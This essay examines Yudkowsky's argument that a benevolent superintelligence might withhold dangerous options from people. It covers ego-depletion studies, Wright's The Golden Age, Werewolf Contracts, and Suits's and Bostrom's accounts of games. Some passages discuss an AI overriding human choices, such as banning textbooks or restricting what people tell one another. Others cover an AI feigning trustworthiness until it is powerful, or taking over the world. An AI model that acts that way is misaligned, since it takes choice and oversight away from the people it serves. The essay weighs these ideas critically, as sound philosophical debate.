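Yudkowsky recalled an experiment about refusing a cookie, probably the one reported in *Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998). Participants assigned to eat radishes instead of tempting chocolates later gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who had not had to control what they ate.

Yudkowsky described people who were free to take the cookie and chose not to, whereas the experimenters decided what the radish eaters should eat. The experiment is therefore about resisting temptation, whether or not people are free to give in to it. If its result is right, forbidding something may not spare people the effort of resisting it. A second experiment by Baumeister and colleagues is closer to Yudkowsky's claim that choosing can be tiring. People who made a meaningful personal choice about how to act also gave up sooner on a later task.

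Later research cast doubt on ego depletion in general. An earlier multi-laboratory test failed to support it, but critics objected that its methods were uncommon in the field. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues therefore asked experts on ego depletion to suggest tasks, and tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Some participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text, following instructions that differed between groups, and then worked on unsolvable puzzles. Others wrote a story, with or without difficult restrictions, and then answered questions that required careful estimation.

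Under rules they had set in advance, Vohs and colleagues excluded 1,068 participants, often for making too many errors or using their phones. Among the rest, the effect was 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. With everyone included, it was 0.08, which was statistically significant but tiny. If the effect were either size, a randomly chosen person who had just exerted self-control would do worse than someone who hadn't about 52 times in 100, rather than the 50 expected by chance. The effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue, so a more tiring first task might have a bigger effect, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

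The evidence that refusing a cookie makes people perform worse afterwards is weak. Refusing one may still be unpleasant at the time, and in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the unpleasantness of resisting temptation doesn't depend on any later loss of mental energy.

### Choosing between evils

The trolley problem and *Sophie's Choice* involve a different harm, having to decide between terrible outcomes. Experiments with jams and film posters cannot show how this affects people, because their participants chose among mostly pleasant things and the stakes were low. Researchers also could not ethically assign people at random to choices like Sophie's.

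The most relevant evidence from these experiments is about responsibility. Iyengar and Lepper suggested that people feel more responsible for their choice when they have many options. Scheibehenne and colleagues later found that large sets of options discouraged people from choosing when they knew they would have to justify their choice. This fits Dworkin's argument that having a choice lets others hold a person responsible for it.

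But fewer options would not have helped Sophie, who had only two children to choose between. She might have been spared if someone else had decided, or if there had been a third option that saved both children.

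## Should a benevolent superintelligence withhold options?

Yudkowsky ended "Harmful Options" by asking whether it is benevolent to offer people choices they are certain to get wrong. He answered later the same day in "Devil's Offers", writing that a benevolent superintelligence (a well-meaning AI far more capable than any human) "may not offer certain choices". Most of his argument concerns offers far more dangerous than everyday choices such as picking from a long dessert menu.

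### A society that refuses nothing

Yudkowsky's example is John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age* (2002, according to Kirkus Reviews). It takes place in the Golden Oecumene, a far-future society that relies on superintelligent machines called Sophotechs. According to Fantasy Literature, the Sophotechs stop people from hurting each other but let them hurt themselves. An adult can have the machines alter his own memory, emotions or judgment.

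Yudkowsky quotes a scene in which the hero, Phaethon, is about to take the tests that would make him an adult. His father, Helion, warns that Phaethon will have godlike powers but merely human passions. An adult can delete his own free will in one rash moment, and nobody may then cure him by force. Phaethon replies that an adult cannot be free to make his own successes without also being free to make his own mistakes.

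According to Wright's appendices to the *Golden Age Trilogy*, the Sophotechs refused political power, and even the vote. The government may not force the society's values on citizens, so a body called the College of Hortators protects those values by organizing boycotts through clauses in private contracts. A boycott might deter a foolish act, but it can't restore a mind that its owner has already destroyed.

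Yudkowsky calls the Sophotechs' offers the great flaw in an otherwise shining utopia, because people there must resist temptation for their entire lives. Long lives make this harder. Suppose someone has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a lapse that ruins them. The risk is less than 1 percent over 80 years, about 10 percent over 1,000 years, and about 63 percent over 10,000 years.

### Gifts, sales and powers people grow into

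"Devil's Offers" distinguishes three ways people could gain a dangerous power. First, they might grow into it. A mind that kept getting smarter would eventually be able to edit its own workings, and could then put itself into permanent bliss. Preventing this would mean monitoring the mind or steering its growth, and Yudkowsky is wary of protecting people from their own powers. Second, a superintelligence might give people a power they could not have acquired themselves. This is the case he objects to, and it is why he called the essay "Devil's Offers" rather than "Dangerous Choices". Third, people might sell such powers to one another. Yudkowsky places this somewhere between the other two cases but doesn't say what should happen.

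Yudkowsky proposes that the more dangerous an act is, the more of the work people should have to do unaided. Someone who wanted to stimulate their brain's pleasure centers would have to find them first, because the superintelligence would not reveal where they are or supply a surgery kit. For the most dangerous acts, people would also have to do the underlying science, and an AI that governed the world might ban standard textbooks in some fields. He hopes that anyone clever enough to succeed would also be clever enough not to go through with it. He admits that he is drifting into science fiction plots here.

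Two of the *31 Laws of Fun* summarize the essay. Under the eighteenth, a world should not constantly offer people huge and dangerous temptations, such as very addictive drugs or a completely realistic virtual world. Under the nineteenth, stopping people who are strong enough to "shoot off their feet" without help may be too much interference. Dangerous options therefore need "correspondingly difficult locks".

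Readers doubted that the ability to open such a lock is a good sign of wisdom. One wrote that recreating a power from scratch is weak evidence that someone will use it well. Another pointed out that changing a brain is easier than working out what has gone wrong with it afterward. A third complained that without textbooks, people would have to discover the dangers by trial and error. Yudkowsky called this "fair enough", explaining that he was used to AI research, where naive attempts failed without hurting anyone. He replied that a lock should be hard enough that anyone who opens it understands the danger, and suggested building an AI alone on a 100 MHz computer as an example.

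Another problem is that the first person to find the pleasure centers could tell everyone else where they are, and the lock would then protect nobody. Banning textbooks might prevent this, but only by restricting what people may tell one another, which goes well beyond declining to make an offer.

### A belief that was easy to sell

Yudkowsky once believed that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. In "Devil's Offers" he says he believed this because it was easy to market, since people find the future less frightening when they imagine controlling it. For example, he knew a man who drove across the country because flying scared him, although flying the same distance is much safer. Yudkowsky writes that he had avoided the opposite view more because he feared what people would say if he defended a paternalistic superintelligence than because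 he feared the superintelligence itself.

This explains why he held the old view but doesn't show that it was wrong, since a belief can be both easy to persuade people of and true. His actual argument is that human choice is fragile and that people distrust paternalism because of their experience with human governments. Officials are as foolish as everyone else, have poor incentives and can be corrupted by power. A superintelligence might have none of these faults, so people could trust it too little.

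Withholding options is the right policy only if the AI is benevolent and can reliably predict human error. The harm prevented must also outweigh the value of having the choice, and withholding must do less damage than warning people, making them wait or asking what they want.

### Whom to trust

Yudkowsky assumes benevolence, and readers of *Harmful Options* immediately questioned that assumption. One reader asked whom people should trust to remove their choices, and whether anyone could be justified in doing so without that trust. Yudkowsky replied that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents and children, because parents know far more than their children, their brains equip them to care about their children, and humanity has long experience of the arrangement. It sometimes goes wrong, but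 he thought leaving children to decide when to trust their parents would be worse.

Like the parents, a superintelligence would know more than those it was deciding for. But its motives would depend on how people built it, and nobody has experience of living under one. Adults might also never catch up with it the way children catch up with their parents. Yudkowsky added that the example was not "a metaphor for anything".

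Another commenter, Phil Goetz, found it "deeply creepy and disturbing" to hear such talk from someone who thought he knew better than almost everyone what was good for them, and who planned to build an AI that would take over the world. Yudkowsky refused to respond, saying that Goetz often misrepresented his opinions despite frequent correction. Goetz maintained that Yudkowsky did intend his AI to be in charge. Goetz's attack was personal, but his point about power applies to anyone who builds such an AI, and calling the AI benevolent does not settle whose idea of a good life it should follow.

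"Devil's Offers" warns against trusting every agent that claims to be trustworthy, especially one weak enough to need human goodwill. An AI that could already do as it liked would have less reason to pretend. But people would have to decide whether to give an AI that much power beforehand, when it might still benefit from pretending. Yudkowsky has since become far more pessimistic about this stage, as his later warnings about extinction show.

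### Predicting a mistake

Research on human biases only partly supports the premise about prediction. Experiments can show that 10 people in 100 will make a certain mistake without showing which 10. Suppose those 10 would each lose 20 units of welfare by misusing a power, while the other 90 would each gain 1. Offering the power to everyone would cause a net loss of 110 units, but withholding it would deprive 90 people of something they would have used well. An AI that could predict individuals would do better to offer it only to the 90, though the other 10 could then infer that the AI expected them to misuse it.

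An option's harm is most likely to outweigh the value of choosing when the harm is irreversible. Someone who destroys their own judgment, for example, also loses the benefit of every later choice. The premise that more options make people worse off is much weaker for ordinary choices, since people in most of the countries surveyed complained more often of too little choice than too much.

It is difficult to separate the choices an AI should help with from those it should refuse. One commenter on "Devil's Offers" wanted the AI to refuse help only when the consequences would be horrifying, such as endless torture or losing one's sense of boredom. Another asked how the AI should classify a decision to live forever without friendship. Someone has to judge how bad such a life would be, and the person who wants to live it may disagree.

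### Warnings, delays and Werewolf Contracts

Yudkowsky thought warnings were inadequate for the worst cases. He wrote in the comments that if people are free to ignore an AI that tells them no, one mistake is still fatal. People are especially likely to ignore the warning if they expect to try out a change to their mind and then reverse it. They may never reverse it, because, as another commenter observed, a change to what someone wants can remove the wish to change back.

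Another reader suggested making people wait, for example by requiring ten continuous hours without a change of mind. Delay works well against brief lapses. If ruin in the earlier example required a lapse in two consecutive years, and one lapse did not make another more likely, the risk over 10,000 years would fall from 63 percent to about 0.01 percent. Waiting would do little for someone with a lasting false belief, who would make the same request at the end, and people would still see the tempting option. But Helion's warning is about rash moments, and a delay could prevent most of the harm from those without taking the choice away.

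People could also limit themselves in advance. The commenter James Miller cited the novel's Werewolf Contracts, which let someone appoint a guardian to keep them from addictions and harmful changes to their own mind, by force if necessary. A single moment of weakness then wouldn't be enough to ruin them. Miller noted that his rationality varied, so his present self would sometimes be a better judge than his future self.

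Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a future one. For example, he asked whether a Christian could sign a contract that let the Church convert them back if they lost their faith. He argued that a society that forbade such contracts would already have a view about which states of mind are bad, and someone would ask why it didn't outlaw those states directly. Miller answered that there are too many possible states to classify beforehand, but a guardian can look at the one that has arisen.

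The contract is also another option people can get wrong. Phaethon refuses to sign one out of pride. Yudkowsky thought that many people would be at least as foolish, and that it was cruel to let them suffer so badly for it. Signing would also hurt Phaethon's pride, so the extra options harm him either way. Society could make the protection automatic and let people opt out, which would help anyone who never got around to signing, but Phaethon would presumably opt out. Asking people first whether they want limits doesn't avoid the problem, because the question is itself an offer, like the unwanted dinner invitation in Velleman's example.

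### Rules that make no exceptions

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), another Fun Theory post, Yudkowsky considers how a superintelligence could help people without taking over their lives. Suppose an AI ensures that someone has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that they will earn $999,750, so it gives them $250. Although they seem to have earned 99.975 percent of the money themselves, they would have had $1,000,000 anyway, because the AI would have given them the whole million if it had predicted that they would earn nothing.

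If the AI instead gives them $1,000,000 whatever they do, they end up with $1,999,750, and every dollar they earn adds a dollar to the total. Yudkowsky suggests that the larger gift interferes less with their life, because the outcome depends more on their own decisions. He describes the underlying wish as not wanting to be "optimized too hard" by an outside agent.

Withholding options case by case resembles the gift of $250. If an AI blocks exactly the choices it expects a person to get wrong, the person avoids disaster however carelessly they would have chosen, so avoiding it is no longer their own achievement.

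Yudkowsky's alternative is a world with improved rules that are stable, easy to understand and the same for everyone. He took the idea from courts, which follow precedent so that people can predict the law and plan around it. People don't pray for gravity to spare their airplanes, because they know gravity has no exceptions, but they would pray to anything like a god. The thirteenth law of fun therefore relies on choosing good rules at the start instead of steering individual lives.

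A rule that no AI will supply brain surgery kits could meet this standard, but it would apply both to the 90 people who would use a kit well and to the 10 who wouldn't. Yudkowsky's preferred form of help therefore gives up much of the advantage of predicting individuals, which was a large part of his case for letting a superintelligence decide. The superintelligence's knowledge of people would still help it choose the rules.

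One commenter doubted that good rules could be simple, and feared that people would end up living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that judges' reasoning is complicated too, but people can predict it because judges think in ways similar to their own. He acknowledged that a world with meddling minds smarter than humans would be less predictable.

Yudkowsky also rejects deception, such as an AI pretending that it won't rescue people, so that they keep making an effort, when in fact it will. He objects that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. The same objection would apply to an AI that concealed which options it was withholding. But if the AI is open about them, people will know that an easier way exists, even though they can't take it.

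### Golfers can always pick up the ball

Yudkowsky's corridor makes a game less fun just by being visible. This is puzzling on the account of games in the philosopher Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), because players can nearly always see an easier way to reach the goal. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits on the "curious state of affairs" in which people adopt rules that require worse means instead of better ones. Golf, for example, is still fun even though players know they could carry the ball to the hole.

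The difference is what counts as success. In "Games and the Good", Hurka and Tasioulas explain that for Suits, a goal like breaking par includes reaching a simpler goal, here getting the ball into the hole, in a specified way. Carrying the ball to the hole doesn't break par. But Yudkowsky's designers built the corridor into the game, so someone who takes it has finished the level. Refusing it means following a rule that the game doesn't contain.

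The designers could leave the corridor open and fix this by recording separately which levels a player finished the hard way. Players could also adopt the rule themselves, although the *Skyrim* player's temptation to lower the difficulty suggests that self-imposed rules take effort to keep.

Suits thought games could occupy a whole society. In his utopia, as Hurka (2019) describes it, people build houses by carpentry and bricklaying because the work requires skill. Hurka agrees that success at something difficult is worth caring about, but also counts pleasure, understanding and love as goods. Yorke (2018) argues in a doctoral dissertation that Suits's case for this utopia fails on its own grounds.

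In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a similar "post-instrumental" condition, in which superintelligence has made human labor obsolete. In an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *The path to utopia* (2024), he proposed that people could build limits into their goals, as golfers do, so that having an AI do the task would not achieve the goal. This solution leaves the easy options available and relies on people to choose goals that exclude them.

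He called such goals artificial purposes, and thought that other people could supply more natural ones. If someone wants a friend to do something personally, an AI cannot do it for the friend. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a wedding speech. Even a very good speech might disappoint the person who asked for it if an AI wrote it. There is no shortcut here for a superintelligence to withhold. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, expects artificial purposes to satisfy some people, while others would still ask what the point was if all human effort was redundant.

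Suits and Bostrom offer less help with the temptations in *The Golden Age*. A golfer who gives in and picks up the ball spoils one round and can play again the next day, but someone who deletes their own judgment may never recover it.
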